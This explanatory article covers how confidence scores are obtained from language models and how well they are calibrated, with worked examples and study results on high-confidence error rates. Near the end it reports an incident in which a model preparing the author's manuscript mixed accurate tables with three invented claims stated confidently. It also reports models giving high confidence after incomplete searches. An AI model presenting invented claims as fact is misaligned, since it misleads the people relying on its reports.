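# Confidence scores from language models, and whether a 95 percent threshold means few errors in technical documents

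## What is a confidence score, and when is it calibrated?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100 percent) meant to give the probability that a language model's output is correct. Language models are programs that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies use them to draft technical documents, such as maintenance procedures and API references, which explain how one piece of software can call another.

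Experts have to spend time checking such drafts, and a confidence score might reduce that time. Suppose a system drafts a thousand procedures, scores each one, releases those at 95 percent or more and sends the rest to a reviewer. The score may come from the model's internal probabilities, from a number the model writes when prompted for its confidence, or from a separate checking program. In each case, the rule makes sense only if the 95 percent is related to how often the released procedures are right. That relationship isn't obvious, partly because people use "95 percent" for at least three different quantities.

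### Three meanings of "95 percent"

Nobody can verify a 95 percent confidence score from a single draft, because whether the draft turns out right or wrong, the result is compatible with a 95 percent chance of being right.

A figure of 95 percent can refer to accuracy over many drafts, as when someone grades 1,000 drafts and finds 950 correct. Calculating accuracy doesn't require confidence scores, and the figure alone doesn't identify which 50 drafts are incorrect.

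In statistics, 95 percent is usually a confidence level, which describes the reliability of an estimate. If an engineer grades 600 released drafts and finds 48 wrong, the observed error rate is 8 percent, and a 95 percent confidence interval around it runs from roughly 6 to 10 percent. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The calculation doesn't use the model's scores, and the confidence level can be 95 percent even when the error rate is high.

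These quantities are easy to confuse because real results combine several percentages. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built an image classifier that declines to answer when its score is low. They reported 2 percent error, guaranteed with probability 99.9 percent, at almost 60 percent coverage. The 2 percent is the frequency of errors among the images the classifier answered, the 99.9 percent is the confidence level of the guarantee, and the 60 percent is the share of images that got an answer, so none of them is the classifier's score on an image.

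### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration ties scores to frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition which, for scored drafts, reads:

P(correct | score = s) = s, for every s from 0 to 1.

Scores are calibrated when, among all drafts with score s, a fraction s is correct. Of 100 drafts scored 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Calibration describes a population of outputs, never a single one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the definition depends on the distribution of questions. Scores that are calibrated on trivia questions may be far off on questions about hydraulic pumps.

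A model can be accurate or calibrated without being both. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 and asked for a probability with every answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7 percent. A human volunteer who got 70.5 percent right had the lowest calibration error, though this is weak evidence because it comes from one person in one sitting. Accuracy figures for models are far easier to find than calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. They offer the review as an illustration rather than a complete survey.

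Calibration is also not enough to make a score useful. A model that reports 0.8 on every draft and is right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its good drafts from its bad ones. A threshold of 0.95 releases no drafts, and a threshold of 0.8 releases all of them, including the 20 percent that are wrong. This model lacks discrimination, the tendency of correct outputs to score higher than wrong ones.

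The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting half, so the constant model gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

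A model can also rank drafts perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 0.99 to every correct draft and 0.96 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, and a reviewer could set the threshold at 0.98 and release only correct drafts. A threshold of 0.95 would release every draft, including the wrong ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise treat their network's outputs only as a ranking, without assuming that the values are true probabilities. A ranking is enough if somebody uses graded data to find the right cut-off, but it gives no reason to think that the cut-off is 0.95.

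### Threshold, coverage and accepted error rate

The threshold is the minimum score at which the system releases an output without further review. Coverage is the share of all outputs that reach the threshold. The accepted error rate, which researchers call selective risk, is the share of released outputs that are wrong.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 drafts reach the threshold and 48 of those 600 are wrong. Coverage is 600/1,000, or 60 percent, and the accepted error rate is 48/600, or 8 percent. Dividing the 48 errors by all 1,000 drafts gives 4.8 percent, which appears to meet a 5 percent target, but a technician who uses a released procedure faces an 8 percent chance that it is wrong. If the threshold was 0.95 and the scores were calibrated, we would expect at most about 30 errors among the 600.

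When a score discriminates, a stricter threshold reduces errors but also lowers coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured both effects on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, using a network that was right on about 93.5 percent of them. When they aimed for at most 5 percent error, the classifier answered 96 percent of the test images and got 4.9 percent of those wrong. Aiming for 1 percent cut the coverage to 79 percent, with 0.9 percent wrong. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), on the automated marking of student answers, uses a practical version of this measure, the fraction of outputs that a user can automate while accuracy stays above a chosen level. A stricter threshold can't reduce the error rate of the constant 0.8 model, because any threshold accepts either all of its answers or none.

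### Measuring calibration on ten graded drafts

Ten drafts are far too few for a real measurement, but enough to show the calculation. Here an engineer has marked each draft as correct (1) or wrong (0).

| Draft | Score | Outcome | (Score − outcome)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9025 |
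| 6 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 |

A reliability diagram plots such data. The analyst sorts the outputs into bins by score and plots each bin's share correct against its mean score. Calibrated scores fall on the diagonal. With bins a tenth wide, the table yields three points: at 0.95 the share correct is 0.80, at 0.70 it is 1.00, and at 0.40 it is 0. The points at 0.95 and 0.40 lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the point at 0.70 lies above it, which indicates underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many outputs are in each bin, so a point based on two drafts looks the same as one based on two thousand. The point at 0.95 is weak evidence here, because a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 would still produce at least one error in five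 drafts about 23 percent of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in bin k, N is the total number of outputs, accₖ is the share of outputs in the bin that are correct, and confₖ is the bin's mean score. For the ten drafts, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.245.

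That figure depends on the bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the eight upper drafts have a mean score of 0.856 and a share correct of 0.875, and the ECE drops to 0.095. With all ten drafts in one bin, it drops to 0.065. The ECE falls because the overconfidence at 0.95 and the underconfidence at 0.70 cancel out inside a wide bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this effect as one of two errors in any binned estimate. The other is sampling noise, which gets worse as bins get narrower and hold fewer drafts, so no bin width is safe from both errors.

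The choice of bins can change published results substantially. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using the same answers and scores each time. The ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty bins of equal width, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. They attribute the differences to the model's repeated use of a few round numbers, which means that moving a bin boundary slightly shifts many answers at once. In an image-recognition experiment in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, when the true error was at least twice that. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use a method that chooses the groups automatically, merging neighbouring groups only where accuracy fails to rise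 with the score. On the ten drafts, it would merge the groups at 0.70 and 0.95.

An average over bins also hides where on the scale the gaps are. Someone who releases drafts at 0.95 cares mainly about the top of the scale. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. But that gap may not matter for release decisions. In the table it is 0.40, in a bin from which the system would never release anything.

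The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score sᵢ and the outcome yᵢ of each output, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

The last column of the table adds up to 1.5025, which gives a Brier score of 0.150. Draft 5, the confident error, accounts for 60 percent of the total. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

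A useful baseline for the Brier score is a model that is right on a fraction a of its outputs and reports a as its confidence every time. Its Brier score is a × (1 − a), which is 0.21 when seven of ten drafts are correct. Its ECE is exactly zero, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that anyone can push ECE toward zero in this way. On the ten drafts, the constant model has a better ECE than the original scores (0 against 0.245) but a worse Brier score (0.21 against 0.150), because the original scores at least separate the drafts at 0.40 from the others.

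The disagreement arises because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for discrimination, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the table, this is 0.070 − 0.130 + 0.210 = 0.150. Two models can therefore get the same score for different reasons. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 (from Anthropic) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103. Claude was right on 76.0 percent of the questions and Gemini on 82.7 percent, so their constant baselines would be about 0.182 and 0.143. Claude's confidence scores improved on its baseline by about twice as much as Gemini's did, and Gemini made up the difference by answering more questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213 with 69.4 percent accuracy, about what it would have scored by giving a confidence of 0.694 on every question.

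### Correct about what?

A confidence score can be interpreted only once we specify the event it refers to. For example, when a model writes the instruction "Tighten the cover bolts to 25 N·m," it assigns a probability to the token "25" given the words before it. There is also a probability that 25 N·m is the right torque for those bolts, which is a claim about the machine. The instruction may be part of a longer answer to a technician's question, and that answer may be part of a whole procedure. The instruction, the answer and the procedure each have their own probability of being free of error. All these probabilities can differ widely.

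In a simpler example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of any one of these strings is a poor measure of how likely the model is to answer Paris, because it also depends on the choice of wording. They therefore group possible outputs that have the same meaning, add up the probabilities within each group, and check whether those sums are calibrated. They point out that a model can be calibrated for one way of grouping its outputs and not for another. A description of a model as calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which event the probabilities refer to.

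On a multiple-choice test, an answer is correct if it matches the answer key. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard open-ended text as unsolved, because there is no agreed definition yet of either confidence or correctness for a long passage. Maintenance procedures and API references are open-ended text. If one engineer fails a draft for any wrong value and another fails it only for an unsafe step, they will get different calibration errors from the same drafts and scores.

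## How is a confidence score obtained from a language model?

The main methods for scoring a model's output differ in what event the score refers to, what access to the model they need, and how much computation they require. Some use only the text the model writes. Others need its token probabilities or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token.

### Token probabilities

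Before each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the picked tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product shrinks as the text gets longer, even if every token has a probability near 1. For a 200-token procedure in which each token has probability 0.99, the product is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

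The usual remedy is to take the n-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the same procedure, this mean is 0.99. The procedure therefore passes a threshold of 0.95 when scored by the geometric mean but fails it when scored by the product. For the product to reach 0.95, the 200 tokens would each need a probability of about 0.9997.

But the geometric mean can be high even when the model is very uncertain about an important token. Suppose the torque value, which could damage the machine if wrong, has a probability of 0.5, and each of the other 199 tokens has a probability of 0.999. The geometric mean is 0.996, well above the 95 percent threshold, while the product is 0.41.

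Neither formula gives the probability that the procedure is right. The product is the probability of one exact wording, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", and the geometric mean isn't the probability of any event.

Researchers have tried to keep irrelevant tokens out of the product. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) scored tool calls, which are commands that a model issues to other software. They left out the formatting tokens that appear in every call, because including them made the score less accurate. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) checked whether the likely alternatives to each token would contradict it before they computed the product. On science answers that averaged hundreds or thousands of tokens, the scores still fell to nearly zero, whether the answers were correct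 or wrong.

Either formula can give some information about whether a short answer is correct. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared the two on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In place of the geometric mean, they report its inverse, perplexity, which ranks answers identically. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia questions and 0.64 on programming problems, while the product had 0.68 and 0.56. On school mathematics, where the model answered without writing out its reasoning first, both fell below 0.5.

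These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the probabilities anyway, but users often can't get access to them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT models are the only major commercial family that still returns token probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google stopped doing so with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

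### P(True)

P(True) estimates the probability that an answer is correct, which is what a reviewer cares about. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). An evaluator shows the model the question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score, whatever the model writes in reply. Since "True", "TRUE" and "True" after a space can be different tokens, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of such variants.

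The method requires one short extra call and access to token probabilities, so it has the same access problem. Its results are uneven. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered the ARC-Challenge science questions. P(True) had a Brier score of 0.36 to 0.37, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.43 for the length-averaged token score and 0.58 for the summed one. P(True) was better than both, but worse than assigning every question a confidence of 0.5, which would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

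P(True) did worse on longer answers. Müller and colleagues found that many models gave P(True) scores close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. They attribute this to post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which in many models puts nearly all the probability on a single token.

### Verbalized confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a typical prompt. Sent in a separate call after the answer, it tells the model to reply with only an integer from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be correct. Software then divides the integer by 100. Dai and Wang instead ask for the answer and the confidence in one call. Either version uses a few tokens and works with any model that returns text, which explains why this is the most common method for commercial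 models.

A prompt that asks the model for a confidence score can specify what the score measures, which is an advantage over token probabilities. For instance, it could ask for the probability that every torque value in a procedure matches the manufacturer's table. But the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text, and this method doesn't base it on a count of past errors.

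Models also round heavily. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its scores. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42 percent of its answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 models most often wrote 90.

This makes a threshold of 0.95 rather arbitrary. Raising it to 0.96 would send 42 percent of GPT-5.2's answers to a reviewer. At 0.95, the score Gemini gives most often passes and the score Llama gives most often does not, regardless of the quality of the answers.

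All the models' scores separated right from wrong answers somewhat better on a coarser scale, from 0 to 20. GPT-5.2's efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95, where an efficiency of 1 means that the scores capture all the information available in the model's answers. On the 0-to-20 scale, a threshold of 0.95 means a score of 19 or 20. Scores on a scale that started at 60 still clustered near the top.

Some systems ask the model for words such as "likely" and convert them to numbers. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, object to assigning one fixed number to each phrase, for example 90 percent to "high confidence". People use that phrase for a range, perhaps 80 to 100 percent, and different readers interpret it differently. They instead represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, fitted in one case to a survey of radiologists. With fixed numbers,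 whether "high confidence" answers pass a 0.95 threshold depends only on the number assigned to the phrase, which is chosen before any answer is checked. None would pass at 90 percent, and all would at 95 percent.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In sample agreement, or self-consistency, the system asks the same question K times and reports the share of samples that gave the most common answer. If eight of ten samples give 25 N·m, the score is 0.8.

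With ten samples, the score can change only in steps of 0.1, so an answer passes a threshold of 0.95 only if all ten samples agree. An answer can pass with one differing sample only if there are at least twenty samples. Small samples are also noisy. If a model would give the same answer 95 percent of the time in the long run, ten samples will all agree only about 60 percent of the time. If it would give the same answer 90 percent of the time, they will still all agree about 35 percent of the time. A threshold of 0.95 on ten samples therefore separates the two cases badly.

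The score estimates how often the model would give the same answer again. This matches the probability that the answer is right only if the model's errors vary from sample to sample. A model that has learned a wrong value can give that value every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 graduate-level science questions ten times each. Average agreement was 0.94, but the majority answer was right only 58 percent of the time.

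Measuring agreement requires only the text of the answers, but the model must generate K answers instead of one. It also requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Matching letters on a multiple-choice test is easy. For calculations, Müller and colleagues used a follow-up prompt to extract the final number from each long answer. They warn that matching is harder for open-ended text, where the grouping step can merge different answers or split equivalent ones. Two drafts of the same maintenance procedure may agree on nine values and differ on the tenth.

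Semantic entropy addresses differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and group those that have the same meaning. A separate model for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, does the grouping. The score is the entropy of the groups:

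H = −Σ_c p_c × ln(p_c)

Here p_c is the share of samples in group c. If all ten samples mean the same thing, H is 0. If eight mean 25 N·m and two mean 30 N·m, H is 0.50. If those two also differ from each other, H rises to 0.64, while plain agreement stays at 0.8. If all ten differ in meaning, H is 2.30. Because lower values indicate higher confidence and H can exceed 1, entropy must be converted to a probability before a 0.95 threshold is meaningful.

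Counting samples, as here, requires only the model's text output. The original method also uses token probabilities, so Ou and colleagues class it as one that needs access to the model's internals. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are arbitrary. If the model makes the same error in every sample, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error.

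### Internal activations

A language model processes text through successive layers, and the last layer determines the next token. MICE, a method by Subramani and colleagues, estimates confidence from how the answer develops across these layers. It converts the activations at every earlier layer into tokens, as if that layer were the last, and measures how similar each resulting text is to the final output. A small classifier then uses these similarities and the product of token probabilities to estimate the probability that the output is correct. The rationale is that an answer that forms gradually over the later layers may be more trustworthy than one that changes abruptly at the end.

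Unlike the methods described so far, MICE has to learn from graded outputs. Its classifier was trained on 1,500 tool calls, 30 for each of 50 APIs, and a call counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference call. The score therefore estimates the probability of a clearly defined outcome, but only the outcome that was graded, so a classifier trained on tool calls doesn't predict whether a torque value is right. MICE also needs the model's weights, which rules out commercial models offered only over the internet.

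On three small Llama models, the product of token probabilities had calibration errors between 0.18 and 0.31. The best MICE versions reduced these to between 0.03 and 0.04. Most of that improvement came from having graded data, because correcting the product with the same 1,500 examples reduced the error about as much. The activations used in MICE led to better decisions about which calls to execute when a wrong call did at least as much harm as a correct one did good.

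### A second model as judge or verifier

A company can also use another model, or the same model in a fresh call, as a judge of the output. The judge can produce a score by any of the methods above. G-Eval, an established technique, prompts the judge for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Other systems prompt the judge for a verdict and a verbalized confidence.

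Hsiao argues that verbalized confidence is now the better choice for recent commercial models, reversing earlier advice. In his prompt, he warns the judge model that it has been overconfident in the past and tells it to argue for both "true" and "false" before deciding. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether statements were faithful to their sources, the prompt reduced calibration error from 8.9 to 3.8 percent. He could compare verbalized scores with G-Eval's only on GPT models. On the newer ones, verbalized scores agreed with expert ratings more closely than G-Eval's did on criteria where experts disagree with each other, such as the relevance of a summary. Agreeing with experts about summaries isn't the same as finding factual errors.

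The event that the score refers to again depends on the prompt. A judge that checks a maintenance procedure against a source document estimates whether the procedure is faithful to that document. If the source has an outdated torque value, a procedure that faithfully repeats it is wrong.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a system in which two models check an answer through dialogue. The prover gives an answer with three to five separately checkable claims. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. This process doesn't produce a score to compare with 0.95, so someone has to measure the error rate of the reported answers.

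The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. The method accepted answers to 77 percent of the questions, and 15.8 percent of those answers were wrong. It used about three calls per question. Forcing the verifier to challenge at least once reduced the error rate to 10.1 percent, but only 65 percent of questions then had accepted answers, and each question took about six calls. Accepting an answer only when all eight samples from Sonnet agreed gave an error rate of 8.5 percent and covered 72 percent of questions, but took eight calls per question.

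The two methods made different mistakes, so combining them may reduce errors. On the 107 questions that both accepted, four answers were wrong (3.7 percent). With so few errors, the true rate could still be above 5 percent.

When a verifier is weak in the subject, the answers it accepts can be less accurate than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, only 15.2 percent of the answers accepted with the same Claude pair were right, 7 percentage points less than for the other answers. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verdicts were useful overall. But on the 25 engineering questions, 5 of the 16 accepted answers were right, compared with 5 of the other 9. The sample is tiny, but engineering is the subject closest to technical documents.

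### Which scores rank errors best?

The most detailed recent comparison is by Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer, on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. The combined score is the plain average of agreement and verbalized confidence. These are the AUROC values:

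| Score | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with verbalized confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. With two samples, the combined score's result was 0.865 on the engineering questions but only 0.654 on law. Averaging the two signals changes what a threshold means, however, because two samples that agree get a combined score of 0.95 when their average verbalized confidence is only 0.90.

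Other studies favour agreement more strongly. Müller and colleagues scored 685,000 long science answers from up to 20 models. They found that only agreement was well calibrated and that verbalized scores were nearly useless for models without long reasoning. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) also ranked agreement above verbalized confidence and perplexity, in a preliminary test with two models. The conflict with Del and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Müller and colleagues judged mainly calibration, with ten samples, and most of the failures they describe are in models that don't reason at length before answering. They saw some improvement in the gpt-oss reasoning models, one of which Del and colleagues also used.

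Ou and colleagues compared 16 methods, and the two with the best overall rank measure how similar the samples are to one another. But that rank averages seven measures, including calibration, on models of at most 4 billion parameters. When judged only on how well they rank errors, both methods did slightly worse than perplexity on trivia and programming for Qwen3-1.7B.

How well verbalized confidence ranks errors depends heavily on the model and the task. Dai and Wang measured an average AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for the small Qwen3-30B across general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For questions about data tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that only one of five models, a Gemini model, did much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.81. That model's AUROC fell to 0.51 when P(True) was used instead. For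 most of the models, altering the input and checking whether the answer changed worked better than either verbalized confidence or P(True). Verbalized confidence works worst in the smallest models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, and that the entropy of their token probabilities separates errors from correct answers better than their stated confidence does.

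Trained estimators can do well on tasks like those they were trained on. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) combines written reasoning about confidence with internal activations and reaches 0.88 on mathematics, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for the verbalized scores of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison isn't quite even, because the estimator was trained on mathematics problems and the commercial models had no comparable training in scoring their own answers.

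A judge is not always better than the model's own score. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports one set of tests on tasks where models carry out many steps with software. The judge did slightly better than verbalized confidence for three of four models (0.96 against 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.6), but much worse for Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.68 against 0.92).

Combining verbalized confidence with a few repeated samples has the best support so far for teams that can see only a model's text. Most of the evidence comes from questions with one checkable answer. The table shows how each method would work with a 0.95 threshold.

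| Method | What the number refers to | Access needed | Extra cost | What passes at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | The model writes this exact text | Token probabilities | Almost none | Hardly any long text |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | No event; an average per token | Token probabilities | Almost none | Many long texts, even with a doubtful value |
| P(True) | The answer is correct, by the model's own check | Token probabilities | One short call | Nearly everything, in models whose scores sit close to 1 |
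| Verbalized confidence | Whatever the prompt asks about | Text | A few tokens | Depends on the model's favourite round number |
| Agreement of ten samples | The model gives the same answer again | Text and a way to match answers | Nine more answers | Only unanimous answers |
| Semantic entropy | No event; the spread of meanings | Text, or token probabilities in the original version | Several more answers and an inference model | Undefined until someone converts the score |
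| Activation classifier | The output would pass the grading used in training | Model weights and graded outputs | Training and extra computation | Depends on the graded outputs |
| Judge model | The output meets the judge's criterion | Text | One call or more | Depends on the judge and its prompt |
| Prover and verifier | No number; an accepted or withheld answer | Text from two models | About three to six calls in total | Not applicable |

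## How often are current models wrong when they report high confidence?

Calibration studies rarely report the error rate for answers scored above 95 percent. Most give averages over all answers, and the more detailed ones group scores from 90 to 100 together. In the study closest to technical documents, 5 to 22 percent of answers in that group were marked wrong, depending on the model and how hard the evidence was to find, although the grading was somewhat too strict. All the scores in this section are verbalized.

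### Scores of 90 or more on document questions

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about a collection of invented finance and insurance documents. Each answer requires linking two to five facts from different places, by the author's count. For example, whether a fund may buy more of a security depends on which version of the fund's rules was in force on a given date, the limit in that version and the fund's current value. Finding the right torque for one revision of a machine can require linking facts in a similar way.

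Each model searched the files with ordinary software tools and returned an answer, a list of evidence files and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Sánchez ran every question three times with a folder that held only the documents containing the answer, and three times with the whole collection, where the model had to find those documents among irrelevant files.

The table shows how often answers with confidence scores from 90 to 100 were wrong. The counts are calculated from the accuracy Sánchez reports for each score range.

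| Model | Wrong, relevant documents only | Wrong, full collection | Mean score in this range, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 21 of 123 (17.1%) | 22 of 118 (18.6%) | 98.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 5 of 97 (5.2%) | 9 of 81 (11.1%) | 93.5 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 7 of 98 (7.1%) | 7 of 85 (8.2%) | 93.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 94.0 |
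| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 of 122 (14.8%) | 21 of 103 (20.4%) | 99.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 15 of 104 (14.4%) | 22 of 101 (21.8%) | 97.4 |
| All six | 71 of 649 (10.9%) | 86 of 564 (15.2%) | 96.2 |

In the full collection, these answers had a mean score of 96.2. If the scores were calibrated, about 4 percent of the answers would have been wrong, but 15 percent were. Only Qwen3.8-Max had an error rate below 5 percent, and only when it was given just the relevant documents. It made 5 errors in 105 answers, so its true error rate could still be around 10 percent.

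The most accurate models didn't always have the most reliable high scores. In the full collection, GPT-5.6 Sol was right more often than Qwen3.8-Max (78.9 against 74.0 percent), but its answers in the top range were wrong almost three times as often as Qwen's. Qwen gave 47 of its 123 answers a score below 90, and 27 of those were wrong, so a threshold of 90 would have filtered out many of its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol gave only five answers a score below 90. When given just the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini scored every answer at 90 or more, so the same threshold wouldn't have filtered out any of them.

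The range from 90 to 100 is also too wide for judging a 95 percent threshold, which concerns only scores from 95 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and Muse Spark averaged 97 or more within the wider range, so most of their answers there were probably above 95, and their error rates above 95 are probably similar to those in the table. The other three models averaged between 93 and 95, so many of their answers must have scored below 95, and their error rates above 95 could be quite different from those in the table.

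A model can also report high confidence after an incomplete search. In the full collection, GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of search budget on 25 answers and had to respond with what it had found. It got 14 of them wrong. It gave only five answers in the whole collection a confidence score below 90, so at least 20 of these 25 had scores of 90 or more.

The error counts include some correct answers, because the grading program searched each response for the expected answer and rejected variants such as "$8.4M" in place of "$8.4 million". When Sánchez added rules for such variants, 46 answers across both conditions changed from wrong to right. Even if all 46 had confidence scores of 90 or more, 111 of the 1,213 answers in that range, or about 9 percent, would still be wrong. He also found that two of the 41 questions were defective, and the table still includes them.

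The number of answers also overstates the amount of evidence, because three runs of one question aren't independent. Sánchez is the sole author and works for the company Toryx. He argues for checking each claim against its source file instead of relying on confidence, and he plans to develop that approach further.

The paper also describes an incident outside the test. In one session, while Sánchez was using Claude Fable 5 to help prepare the manuscript, the model combined accurate tables from the result files with three invented claims about the study, including a wrong description of what a program did. The invented claims were stated in the same confident tone as the measured figures. Sánchez checked the files after noticing that the model's account of the experiment was inconsistent. This is a single case without numerical scores, so it can't show how often such errors happen. But a maintenance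 manual also mixes figures with explanations, and a reviewer who checks only the figures would miss this kind of error.

### Confident errors and the accepted error rate

In the full collection, 72 percent of the wrong answers had scores of 80 or more. It would be easy to misread this as meaning that answers with such scores were wrong 72 percent of the time. The correct figure is 18 percent. These are the counts for all answers that came with a numerical score:

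| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 80 or more | 539 | 120 | 659 |
| Score below 80 | 17 | 47 | 64 |
| Total | 556 | 167 | 723 |

The 72 percent is 120/167, the share of errors that were confident. The 18 percent is 120/659, the share of confident answers that were errors. Only the second is the accepted error rate for a threshold of 80. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(wrong | high score) = P(high score | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(high score)

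With the numbers from the table, this is 0.72 × 0.23 / 0.91, or about 0.18.

The share of a model's errors that are made with high confidence can be very different from the error rate among its high-confidence answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gives every answer a confidence score of 99, and gets two wrong. All of its errors were made with high confidence, but only 0.2 percent of its accepted answers are wrong.

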